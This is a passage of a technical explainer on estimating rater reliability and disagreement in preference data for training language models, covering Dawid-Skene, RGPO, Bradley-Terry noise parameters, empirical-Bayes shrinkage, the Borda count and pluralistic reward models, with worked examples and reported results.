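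All of these theorems guarantee that unlimited labels will reveal the reliabilities if the model is right, but they don't show whether it is. With only three raters and two answers, the labels can rarely show that the model is wrong, because three reliabilities are fitted to three agreement rates. With a fourth rater, four reliabilities have to fit six agreement rates, so the rates can contradict the model.

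### Difficulty, ordered scores and raters with few labels

Dawid and Skene's model gives each rater the same error rates on every pair, although some pairs are harder to judge than others. Suppose three equally good raters are each right 95% of the time on easy pairs and 55% on hard ones, and half the pairs are hard. Their average reliability is 0.75, but any two of them agree 70.5% of the time, which gives a reliability of 0.82 under the agreement formula. The model overestimates all three raters' reliability because their errors tend to fall on the same pairs.

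A model known as GLAD adds a difficulty for each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula:

P(rater m labels item i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_m β_i))

Here α_m is the rater's ability and β_i is larger for easier items. If A, B and C have their usual reliabilities at β = 1, then at β = 0.25 these fall to 0.63, 0.55 and 0.53. On such hard pairs A is only slightly more reliable than the others, and A's vote outweighs theirs by less because every vote counts for little. However, Ibrahim and Fu note that it is unclear whether models with these extra item-difficulty parameters are identifiable.

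*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further and gives each comparison its own reliability weight w, the probability that the label reports the true preference and not its opposite. The language model being trained takes the place of a second rater. If it currently gives a probability of q to the preference that the label reports, then

2 × P(label as observed) − 1 = (2w − 1)(2q − 1)

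This is the same agreement formula as before. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of one half makes the comparison uninformative, and a weight below one half reverses the label. The method could therefore reverse a correct label if the language model's preference is wrong.

Scores need different treatment because they have an order. A model that treats 1 to 5 as five unrelated labels needs 20 free parameters for each rater, compared with 2 for a choice between two responses. It also does not account for the fact that confusing 4 with 5 is a smaller mistake than confusing 1 with 5. One remedy is to replace each score with four yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is above 2, and fit a two-answer model to each. The results still depend on how each person uses the scale, which the next section covers.

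Raters with few labels are the most common difficulty in practice. Someone who has judged three pairs and matched the consensus on one has an estimated reliability of 0.33, but three labels are too few for a reliable estimate. Bayesian versions of the model start from a prior, an assumed spread of reliabilities across the pool, which pulls each estimate towards the average. This pull is called shrinkage. In a simple case, a prior can work like 20 imaginary labels, 13 of which are correct, so the rater's estimate becomes (13 + 1) / (20 + 3) = 0.61. Someone who matched the consensus on 100 of 300 pairs would get 0.35, because the real labels outnumber the imaginary ones.

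*RE-PO* (2025) tried different priors on MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons by 227 raters. A group of raters still had low estimated reliability when the prior average accuracy was set to 95% or 99%, so the prior alone did not produce the low estimates. But the method estimates reliability partly from how well a person's labels match the language model's developing preferences, so it could group a careful rater who has unusual tastes with careless ones.

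### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues published Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which applies Dawid and Skene's model to language model training. RGPO first runs the EM algorithm on labels with three possible values: response 1, response 2 or a tie. It then assigns each comparison its most probable answer and discards the ties. It trains on the rest, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree.

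RGPO reduces the weight of disputed comparisons only mildly. It calculates s, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 when the reliability-weighted votes are evenly split to 1 when they are unanimous, and converts it to a training weight of ½(tanh(s) + 1). This weight ranges from 0.50 to 0.88, so the most disputed comparison still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one. The method would train on response 1 with a weight of 0.51 for the pair where A opposes B and C, using the reliabilities above.

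The researchers used two datasets, MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, and a part of HelpSteer2 with 11,824 pairs. They trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using DPO and two variants of it, SimPO and IPO, with and without RGPO. They then tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult questions. The score on each is a win rate, the percentage of questions on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a reference model's. AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

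The table gives some of the results from Huang and colleagues, as percentages without and then with RGPO.

| Model, dataset and method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MultiPref, DPO | 39.5 → 40.7 | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 |
| Qwen, MultiPref, DPO | 49.7 → 51.2 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| Qwen, MultiPref, SimPO | 69.1 → 85.4 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
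| Llama, HelpSteer2, SimPO | 12.3 → 25.6 | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2, IPO | 40.6 → 40.0 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

The win rate rose in 32 of the 36 comparisons and fell in 4. All four falls were with Qwen, and the largest was 1.1 points. The paper marks 15 of the 32 rises as statistically significant, and 10 of those are with SimPO. Some of the largest gains recovered losses that training had caused. Before any training on HelpSteer2, Llama won 36.9% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. SimPO reduced this to 6.1%, and RGPO raised it only to 26.1%, so Llama did better on that benchmark without this training.

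RGPO changed which comparisons the models learned from. On MultiPref, counting all raters' votes equally gave a tie on 12% of comparisons, while RGPO inferred a tie on 29%. On HelpSteer2, the share rose from 12% to 32%. Huang and colleagues suggest that RGPO detects ambiguous comparisons on which a simple vote would force a choice. That may be right, but the middle category in Dawid and Skene's model doesn't have to mean that raters saw the responses as equal. The EM algorithm can use it for any comparisons with a similar pattern of labels, including those on which half the raters firmly prefer one response and half the other.

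RGPO discards ties, so it trained on about 7,400 MultiPref comparisons, while the simple vote left about 9,200. Having 19% fewer comparisons probably explains the paper's finding that RGPO shortened training by 19%.

RGPO estimates a rater's reliability by averaging the three diagonal entries of their confusion matrix, which are the probabilities of a correct label when response 1 is better, when response 2 is better and when they tie. A rater whose labels are unrelated to the true answer scores one third, not one half. A rater who never labels a tie scores at most two thirds, even if they always identify the better response. The average on MultiPref was 0.65, so many raters with middling scores may simply have been reluctant to label ties.

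A few raters scored below 0.4, and Huang and colleagues found that most of these had judged very few comparisons. RGPO uses no prior, so nothing pulls these unstable estimates towards the average. The model also uses one confusion matrix per rater for all comparisons, so a rater who received mostly ambiguous comparisons can get a low score, although the researchers say their scores do not unfairly penalise such raters.

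HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the list, from first to sixth, as a rater. Position carries some information, since the six positions had estimated reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70 and some had more generous scores than others. But one position may combine labels from many people, so its reliability can't be taken as any one rater's. RGPO still raised 16 of the 18 win rates on this dataset. The researchers take this as a sign that the method works with incomplete records. It could equally mean that much of the gain comes from something other than knowing who is reliable, such as discarding disputed comparisons.

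### What a higher win rate shows

Other experiments give some idea of where the gains come from. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 2.9 points. Using the EM estimates without the training weights raised it by 1.7 points. Keeping the weights but replacing the estimates with a simple vote gave a win rate 1.2 points lower than ordinary DPO. This suggests that the inferred answers matter more than the weights. But a much simpler method, removing the 4% of labels that raters had marked as unsure or random guesses, gained 1.5 points.

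RGPO has a coefficient that controls how sharply the training weights rise with agreement, and changing it can shift the win rate by a similar amount. Across the six values the researchers tried, the Arena-Hard win rate ranged from 44.3% to 46.6%, compared with 43.7% for DPO alone. The reported result uses the value that scored highest on this benchmark. The paper lists a single random seed, so it doesn't show how much the win rates would vary between training runs.

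Even with more careful experiments, the results would depend on the judge, which in both benchmarks is a language model. The researchers identify the reference models, two versions of GPT-4, but not the judge. A higher win rate shows that training on RGPO's answers produced responses that this judge prefers. It would be evidence that RGPO recovers human preferences better only if the judge's preferences matched those of the raters, or those that the raters would endorse on reflection.

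There are reasons to doubt this. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for automatic judges' tendency to favour long answers, but not for any bias towards a confident tone or tidy formatting. With RGPO and SimPO, Qwen beat GPT-4 Turbo on 85% of the AlpacaEval 2 instructions. People are unlikely to prefer such a small model's answers that often. If the raters and the judge both overrate fluent prose, a method that reproduces the raters' shared bias more faithfully will raise the win rate, while one that recovered a real preference for short answers could lower it.

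A more direct test is to hide one rater's label and see how well the others predict it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this with HelpSteer3, whose raters rate the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. The test uses pairs with at least three labels where the remaining raters all prefer the same response. The paper concludes that stronger preferences help predict whether the hidden rater agrees, but the test does not show that the steps on the scale are equal.

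The same approach could compare RGPO with a simple vote. The developer would hide one of the four labels on some MultiPref comparisons, fit each method to the remaining labels, and check which method better predicts the hidden ones. Dawid and Skene's model makes such predictions directly. If A picks response 1 and C picks response 2, it gives B a 0.64 probability of picking response 1, whereas a simple vote is tied. This test replaces the judge's preferences with those of people in the pool, but it can't show that the pool is right, because the rater whose label is hidden may share the others' mistakes.

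## Fitting a scale and a noise level for each rater

A rater's reliability measures how often they pick the better response, but not how much better they think it is or how they would score it. The models in this section give each response one reward, shared by all raters, and let raters differ in how they turn that reward into a label. The next section covers models that give groups of raters separate rewards.

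### Offsets and slopes

For scores, the usual model is a straight line for each rater:

score from rater j = a_j + b_j × r + noise

The offset a_j is the score that the rater gives to a response with a reward of zero. The slope b_j is the number of points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward. Suppose response 1 has a reward of 2.0 and response 2 a reward of 1.2. Leaving out the noise, three raters might score them like this:

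| Rater | Offset | Slope | Response 1 | Response 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| D | 35 | 10 | 55 | 47 | 8 |
| E | 20 | 20 | 60 | 44 | 16 |

D is 15 points harsher than A, but the difference between D's two scores is the same as A's. When one rater judges both responses, subtracting the scores gives b_j × (r₁ − r₂), and the offset cancels. The offsets don't cancel between raters, so comparing A's 62 for response 2 with D's 55 for response 1 would put the responses in the wrong order. A developer who turns scores into comparisons should therefore pair scores from the same person.

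A bias that affects only one of the two responses also remains after the subtraction, as the lean towards the left did in the leftovers example. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that estimate such biases for each rater. FactorBT estimates bias from irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen, and BARP estimates bias towards items from a particular group.

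We can estimate only the differences between offsets from the scores. Adding 10 points to every rater's offset and subtracting 10 from a level common to all raters leaves every predicted score unchanged. Fitting software therefore sets the average offset to zero by convention. For A, D and E, it would report offsets of +15, 0 and −15 and add the other 35 points to the common level. Any generosity that all the raters share would be hidden in that level, as a later section explains.

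### A noise parameter in the logistic rule

For comparisons, the model adds one number per rater to the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(rater j prefers 1 to 2) = σ(β_j × (r₁ − r₂))

The larger β_j is, the less noisy the rater's choices. With a reward gap of 1, a rater with β = 0.5 chooses the better response with probability 0.62, one with β = 1 with probability 0.73, and one with β = 2 with probability 0.88. A rater with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative β tends to choose the worse response. β_j also depends on the rater's scale, although many papers call it the rater's rationality or competence. If raters choose by comparing two private scores, β_j is proportional to the slope divided by the amount of noise. A rater who sees little difference between responses can therefore have the same β as one who sees a large difference but judges carelessly.

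This model makes close pairs harder for every rater, as GLAD does, but uses the reward gap in place of the item's easiness. A fixed reliability doesn't account for how close a pair is. At a reward gap of 1, the β values that match the reliabilities of A, B and C equal their voting weights from the previous section.

Shejole and colleagues describe a version of Crowd-BT, an older model, in which a rater follows the Bradley-Terry rule with some probability and the reversed rule otherwise. If that probability is 0.9, the rater chooses the better response 68% of the time at a gap of 1 and 89% at a gap of 5. A rater with β = 0.78 does about as well at a gap of 1 but reaches 98% at a gap of 5. Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who occasionally click the wrong button, even on easy pairs, while the β model suits raters who struggle only when the responses are close.

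### Why the labels determine only a product

The label probabilities depend on β_j and the reward gap only through their product. If A chooses response 1 in 88% of readings, the product is about 2, which fits β = 2 with a gap of 1, β = 1 with a gap of 2, or β = 4 with a gap of 0.5. More pairs and raters can't show which values are right, because multiplying every reward by c and dividing every β by c leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Setting c = −1 flips the sign of every reward and every β, which is the sign problem from the previous section.

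The labels do determine the ratios between raters' β values. If B chooses the same response 62% of the time, B's β times the reward gap is 0.5, so A's β is four times B's whatever the gap is. After each round of fitting, Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by shifting the rewards to average zero and rescaling them so that their root mean square (the square root of the average squared reward) is 1. They then adjust every β to compensate.

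A fitted β of 1 therefore has no meaning on its own. Doubling every rater's noise has the same effect on the labels as halving the differences in reward between responses. The scale also matters when a developer trains a language model on the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

### What the noise parameter adds on real data

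Shejole and colleagues tested eight methods on two sets of comparisons with known answers. In the larger set, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two people in photographs was older. In the smaller set, 624 workers made 11,763 judgements about which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows how often three of the methods put a pair of items in the right order.

| Method | Age | Reading difficulty |
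|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all workers alike | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| β for each worker, fitted by the researchers' own method | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On the photographs, modelling each worker gained only 0.2 points, probably partly because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions with large age gaps, so few bad workers were left. On the passages, Crowd-BT gained 2 points. The differences became large when the researchers added simulated workers who chose at random, always chose the same side or gave reversed answers. As the share of these workers rose to 44%, the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking got much worse, while the models with a β for each worker held up best.

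The extra parameters can reduce accuracy when labels are scarce. In simulations without adversarial workers, the models that estimated each worker's competence did best when comparisons were plentiful but lost some accuracy when there were few. A developer with well-screened raters and only a few labels from each may gain little from estimating β.

### Choosing which rater to ask

A developer can use differences between raters to decide whom to ask next, instead of correcting for them afterwards. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) presents an early method for this. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For each new pair, it calculates which rater's answer would make that distribution most accurate on average, asks that rater, and updates the distribution by Bayes' theorem.

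The most consistent teacher is often not the best one to ask. If one response is slightly better than the other, a perfectly consistent teacher always chooses it, so even a thousand answers would show only which one is better. A noisier teacher sometimes chooses the worse response, and the frequency of those mistakes shows how small the gap is.

Liu and colleagues give a formula for the information in a comparison, which we can use to calculate the size of this effect. With a β for each rater, one answer gives β² × p × (1 − p) units of information about the gap, where p is the probability that the rater chooses the better response. At a gap of 1, the information is 0.20 for β = 1, 0.42 for β = 2 and 0.28 for β = 4, but only 0.005 for β = 10. It is highest at β = 2.4, where the rater is right about 92% of the time. For a gap of 0.1 the best β is 24, so very consistent raters are most useful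 on close pairs.

Barnett and colleagues tested the method on simulated restaurant recommendations, with 21 teachers whose β values ran from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, it learned the rewards more accurately than always asking the most consistent teacher, asking one at random or always asking a teacher with β = 1. It first asked consistent teachers, to learn which features were good or bad, and then noisier ones, to learn how good or bad those features were.

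The design of the experiment favours noisy teachers. The ranges the researchers chose for the restaurants' features and weights imply that a typical pair differed by around 30 units of reward. At that gap, a teacher with β = 1 almost never makes a mistake, so most of the 21 teachers could reveal little more than which restaurant had the higher reward. The researchers also assumed that the learner knew every teacher's β in advance. Without that knowledge, a teacher's mistakes show how large one gap is compared with another but not the absolute size of either.

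Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, added a penalty for asking and a planner that looks several steps ahead. At each step, their system either acts on what it has learned or asks a particular teacher. They also give a procedure for estimating β from data. Their simplest method avoids the scale problem by assuming that the learner knows the lowest and highest possible utilities.

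In their main experiment, a system recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which types of paper are more relevant. The professors' β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 20 simulated problems, the planner earned more reward when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. This is unsurprising, because two of the three professors are close to guessing. For a relevance gap of 3, the professor with β = 0.01 picks the more relevant type only 51% of the time. The planner also beat methods that explore for a fixed period and then act on what they have learned, but those methods estimated relevance only from the β = 0.01 professor's answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence for avoiding useless raters than for choosing well among decent ones.

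Both methods give each rater a single β for every subject, although the same person may judge recipes well and code badly. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets a rater's β vary with the kind of question and chooses each pair and its rater together. It uses D-optimal design, which picks the questions expected to leave the least overall uncertainty about the reward's parameters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes the noise level a function of the rater's measured characteristics and estimates that function together with the reward. The function could give a sensible starting value for a new rater, but only if people with the same characteristics are similarly noisy.

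### Shrinkage step by step

Many raters judge too few items for us to fit a reliable line or β to each one. The method in the previous section addresses this by adding imaginary labels, but the developer has to choose how many. Empirical-Bayes methods instead use the raters' data to determine how strongly to pull each estimate towards the average.

Take slopes as an example. The first step is to fit each rater's line separately and work out how much its slope would vary if the same person scored a fresh set of responses. This is the sampling variance:

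V_j = noise variance / (number of scores × variance of the rewards)

If the noise has a standard deviation of 24 points and the rewards have a variance of 4, the estimate of a rater's scale from 12 scores has a sampling variance of 576 / (12 × 4) = 12.

The second step is to estimate how much raters truly differ. The fitted slopes vary partly because raters differ and partly because each fit is imprecise, so

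variance between raters = variance of the fitted slopes − average sampling variance

If the fitted slopes have a variance of 16 and the average sampling variance is 12, the variance between raters is 16 − 12 = 4. When the subtraction gives a negative number, the method replaces it with zero, and every rater gets the average slope.

The third step is to calculate the weight on the rater's own estimate, which is the variance between raters divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance. Here it is 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25. If the population slope is 10 and the rater's own estimate is 16, then

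shrunk slope = 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 10 = 11.5

With four times as many scores, the sampling variance would fall to 3, the weight would rise to 0.57 and the shrunk slope would be 13.4. The same calculation works for offsets.

The expected squared error is 12 for the rater's own slope, 4 for the population slope, and 0.25² × 12 + 0.75² × 4 = 3 for the weighted average. The weighted average is better only on average over raters. If a rater's true slope really is 16, their own estimate would have been more accurate, because shrinkage treats much of what is unusual about them as chance.

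### PEBS

*PEBS* (Per-rater Empirical-Bayes Shrinkage; Raj, 2026) applies this method to reward models. It leaves the reward model unchanged and fits an offset and a slope for each rater, which convert the model's reward into that rater's predicted score. It then shrinks the offsets and slopes towards the population average.

Raj trained a reward model on comparisons from PRISM and tested the fit on the 1,394 raters who had given at least six scores. Raj split each rater's scores into five parts, fitted the line on four and predicted the fifth. The error is the root mean square difference between the predicted and actual scores, in points out of 100.

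| Prediction | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | baseline |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the 8.58% reduction comes from fitting a separate line for each rater, and shrinkage adds about 1.6 percentage points. Offsets matter much more than slopes. Shrunk offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and Raj found a similar gain even after shuffling the rewards. The method mainly corrects for some people giving higher scores than others, which doesn't require a reward model. The remaining error of 23 points is also large.

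The gain is smaller in stricter tests. It was 7.55% when the method predicted each rater's later scores from earlier ones, and 5.88% when it predicted scores in conversations not used to fit it. On PluriHarms, the dataset of harm scores, the gain was 9.66%. There, shrinking only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse, so the result supports the combined method but not the explanation that fits PRISM. On MultiPref, whose raters choose from five ordered categories, the gain was only 0.47%, although a formula based on the method's assumptions had predicted 18%. Raj attributes this to the assumption that raters' deviations follow a bell curve.

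PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of PRISM raters. With about three scores per person, it did worse than a single line fitted to all raters. It needed five scores per person to do better, while separate lines without shrinkage needed 20. PEBS also uses one noise level for the whole pool, so it gives a careless rater's line the same weight as a careful rater's if both scored equally many and equally varied responses. Age, gender, education and politics explained almost none of the differences in raters' offsets and slopes, so a developer can't replace a person's own scores with an average for their demographic group.

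The correction also leaves each rater's ranking of responses unchanged, whatever the offset, as long as the slope is positive. Raj found one rater with a slightly negative slope, but the model correctly predicted the rater's choice in 68.34% of pairs both with and without the individual corrections. PEBS can therefore improve predictions of the score a rater will give a response, but not of which of two responses they will prefer.

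It can change how confident the second prediction is. The Bradley-Terry loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, fell by 5.7% on PRISM, though the typical pair hardly changed. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, but this is hard to reconcile with offsets cancelling within a pair. In another experiment, Raj relabelled comparisons with the corrected rewards and trained new language models on them. The share of correct predictions for unseen raters rose by 12.9 percentage points with one base model. But the correction keeps each rater's order, so the uncorrected rewards should have produced almost the same labels, and the gain probably comes from the relabelling itself.

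A rater can also have a low slope because they use only a narrow part of the scale or because they disagree with the reward model about what makes a response good. Raj concludes that the variation in slopes on PRISM comes mainly from differences in what raters value, not from noise in their scores. Shrinkage pulls the slopes of both kinds of rater towards the average without distinguishing between them.

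## Deciding whether disagreement is error or a difference in preference

The models described so far account for raters who are careless, harsh or inconsistent, but not for raters who have different preferences. These models suit disagreements about how long leftovers keep, but not disagreements about how long an answer should be.

### What a one-answer model does to a minority

Five raters compare many pairs in which response 1 is always detailed and response 2 always brief. Three raters like detail and always choose response 1, while the other two like brevity and always choose response 2. Nobody makes a mistake. Dawid and Skene's model, which assumes one true answer per pair, can fit these labels by treating response 1 as the true answer every time, with a reliability of 1 for the three raters and 0 for the two. It can fit them equally well by treating response 2 as the true answer and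 swapping the reliabilities, because both solutions give the observed labels a probability of 1. This is the sign problem again, and more labels of this kind can't solve it.

The result then depends on where the EM algorithm starts. It stays at the solution in which detail is correct if it starts from the majority vote, and at the opposite solution if it starts from the labels of the two raters who like brevity. The assumption that the pool beats chance on average also favours detail, because the average of u is (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2. Here that amounts to assuming that the majority's taste is correct. The model reverses the votes of raters with a reliability below 0.5, so it would also count the two minority raters' later choices of a brief response as evidence for the detailed one.

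In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated less extreme disagreement. They divided 150 artificial raters into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, made them answer at random some of the time, and varied the share of items on which the groups held different opinions. Five methods that infer one answer per item, including majority vote and Dawid and Skene's model, recovered the majority's opinions well throughout, but got more of the minority's wrong as the groups disagreed more. Estimates of individual raters also became less accurate. MACE, a one-answer model that estimates how often each rater answers carelessly, produced competence estimates that correlated at 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for the researchers' own model, which allows each group its own answer. A developer who used the MACE estimates to dismiss weak raters could also dismiss careful ones.

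### Hidden context and the Borda count

Many developers pool everyone's comparisons and train one reward model on them without estimating reliability. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which criterion they applied. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users and badly harms the few who need it.

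Pooled training provably follows a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to an alternative, averaged over the other candidate responses. With unlimited comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses in order of their Borda counts.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the win rate that the model predicts for each response, averaged over its opponents z, equals the observed one:

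Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The proof assumes that the model can assign any reward to any response. Real reward models score all responses with the same parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases where such a model ranks two responses in the opposite order from every rater.

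Two responses are enough to show what the rule leaves out.

| | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 40% of raters | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Response 2 | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

If people always choose the response they value more, response 1 wins 60% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry rule converts this into a reward advantage of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, so training favours response 1 although response 2 has the higher average value. A better algorithm would not help, because the labels would be the same if the 40% valued response 2 at 0.1 instead of 10, which would lower its average value from 4 to 0.04. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context.

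Noise can change the winner in this example. If these values were rewards in the Bradley-Terry rule, the 60% would choose response 1 only 73% of the time and the others would almost never choose it, so it would win only 44% of comparisons. People make more mistakes when they care little, so the error rate carries some information about the strength of preferences, but not enough to recover the average value. Halpern and colleagues point out that even with two responses, populations with different averages can produce the same win rate unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage.

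With three responses, the Borda count can also fail to rank first a response that beats every other one. For example, if 60% of raters rank a long answer first, a medium one second and a one-line one last, and 40% rank them medium, one-line, long, then the long answer beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But its average win rate is 0.6, while the medium answer's is (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7, because everyone prefers medium to one-line. If each pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the medium answer a reward about 0.3 higher than the long one.

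Whether that is a good result depends on what the developer wants. The Borda count favours responses that few people object to, and critics say it rewards blandness. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of pairs they win, so the long answer would come first. The raters who like long answers could also put them first under the Borda count by falsely claiming to prefer one-line answers to medium ones. The win rates would then be 0.6 for long, 0.5 for one-line and 0.4 for medium.

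Ordinary noise does much less harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled training ranks responses by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response and the distribution of that variation is not too unusual. Problems arise when hidden context affects some responses more than others, as in the Pell Grant example.

### Giving each response a range of rewards

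To show where hidden context matters, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible rewards. The simpler version estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response:

P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve similar to σ. The categorical version spreads probability over a fixed set of evenly spaced rewards.

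In the main experiment of a 2023 study, researchers trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They did not give the model the instructions behind each label. They then gave it pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful reply above the safe one. They also measured how often it agreed with raters about which of two responses to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

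| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, all labels, average reward | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, all labels, lowest 1% of rewards | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses the reward that a response exceeds with 99% probability, so a response scores well only if almost none of its possible rewards are low. This caution produced the improvement, since the same model did worse than the standard one when the researchers used its average reward instead. The method also gave a sign that something was missing. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in reward with helpfulness labels alone and 77% with harmlessness labels alone, but 53%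 when the researchers combined them.

The experiment is weaker evidence about differences in taste. The developers themselves wrote the two instructions that served as its hidden context, and they tested reward models on ready-made replies without training an assistant. Choosing by the lowest 1% also gives a small minority close to a veto, which is sensible for harmful replies but less so for long ones.

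Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone do not determine the means and standard deviations, for the same reason that they determine only the product of β and the reward gap.

To address this, Fang and colleagues add two coarse labels to each response, recording whether it exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% probability of exceeding the first and a 50% probability of exceeding the second. Its mean and standard deviation must then both be 1. They report better results than with other reward models on four datasets, including MultiPref. However, they took the coarse labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the scale on which their model measures human disagreement comes from automatic judges.

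### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

A wide range of rewards for a response shows that people may disagree about it, but not who likes it. To find that out, a developer needs to know which labels came from the same person or group. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous labels can recover how much preferences vary. Most practical methods work this way. Pairs of labels from the same person are enough to recover this variation.

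Once the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, a difference between groups can be treated as bias or as preference. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, compared raters who labelled the same Wikipedia comments. Native English speakers called 16.9% of comments toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%. Raters over 30 called 15.1% toxic and younger raters 12.5%. The paper's model, GroupAnno, treats such differences as bias. It assumes that each comment has one true label and gives each rater an error tendency made up of an overall average, an effect for each demographic group and a personal effect. The group effects provide a starting estimate for raters who have labelled few comments.

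By contrast, NUTMEG assumes that every item has a separate true label for each group. The labels don't show which model suits the toxicity data. Non-native speakers may miss some insults, which would be an error, or they may have a higher threshold for calling a comment toxic, which would be a difference in judgement. The evidence for bias in the GroupAnno study is also partly circular, because the researchers measured each rater's errors against the majority vote.

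NUTMEG needs enough raters from each group. In the simulations, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the opinions of a group that made up 30% of the pool, but a group that made up 10% needed more than 15 labels per item. With five labels per item, about 59% of items would get no label from the smaller group, compared with 17% for the larger one.

Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on real data to predict each group's labels. Training on NUTMEG's labels improved the predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They suggest that the offensiveness ratings did not vary systematically by group. This fits the earlier finding that age, education and politics explained almost none of the differences between PRISM raters. NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a group gives the same answer unless they are careless, so it treats a minority within a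 group just as Dawid and Skene's model treats a minority within the pool.

A mixture model doesn't need demographic labels. It assumes several hidden groups and estimates each group's rewards from the comparisons. *MiCRo* (2025) fits one Bradley-Terry model per group and lets each group's share depend on the question. The developer has to choose the number of groups, and the people in a group may have similar tastes or make similar mistakes.

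Developers can also give each person a reward function. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, in which everyone shares a few basic reward functions but has their own weights for combining them. A new person's weights can be learned from very few comparisons, but the method cannot capture a taste that the shared functions leave out. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single model can infer a new person's rewards from a handful of their choices. It assumes that each person follows the Bradley-Terry rule with their own rewards, so a consistent habit, such as trusting confident prose, would be treated as part of the person's preferences.

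A developer who only needs to reproduce the split of opinion can use a small set of reward functions, chosen so that the share favouring each response matches the share of raters who favour it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that if the set consists of the reward functions of k randomly chosen raters, the average squared error in that share is at most 1 / (4k). With 25 functions this limit is 0.01, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points, however large the pool of raters is.

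### Signs that help to tell error from taste

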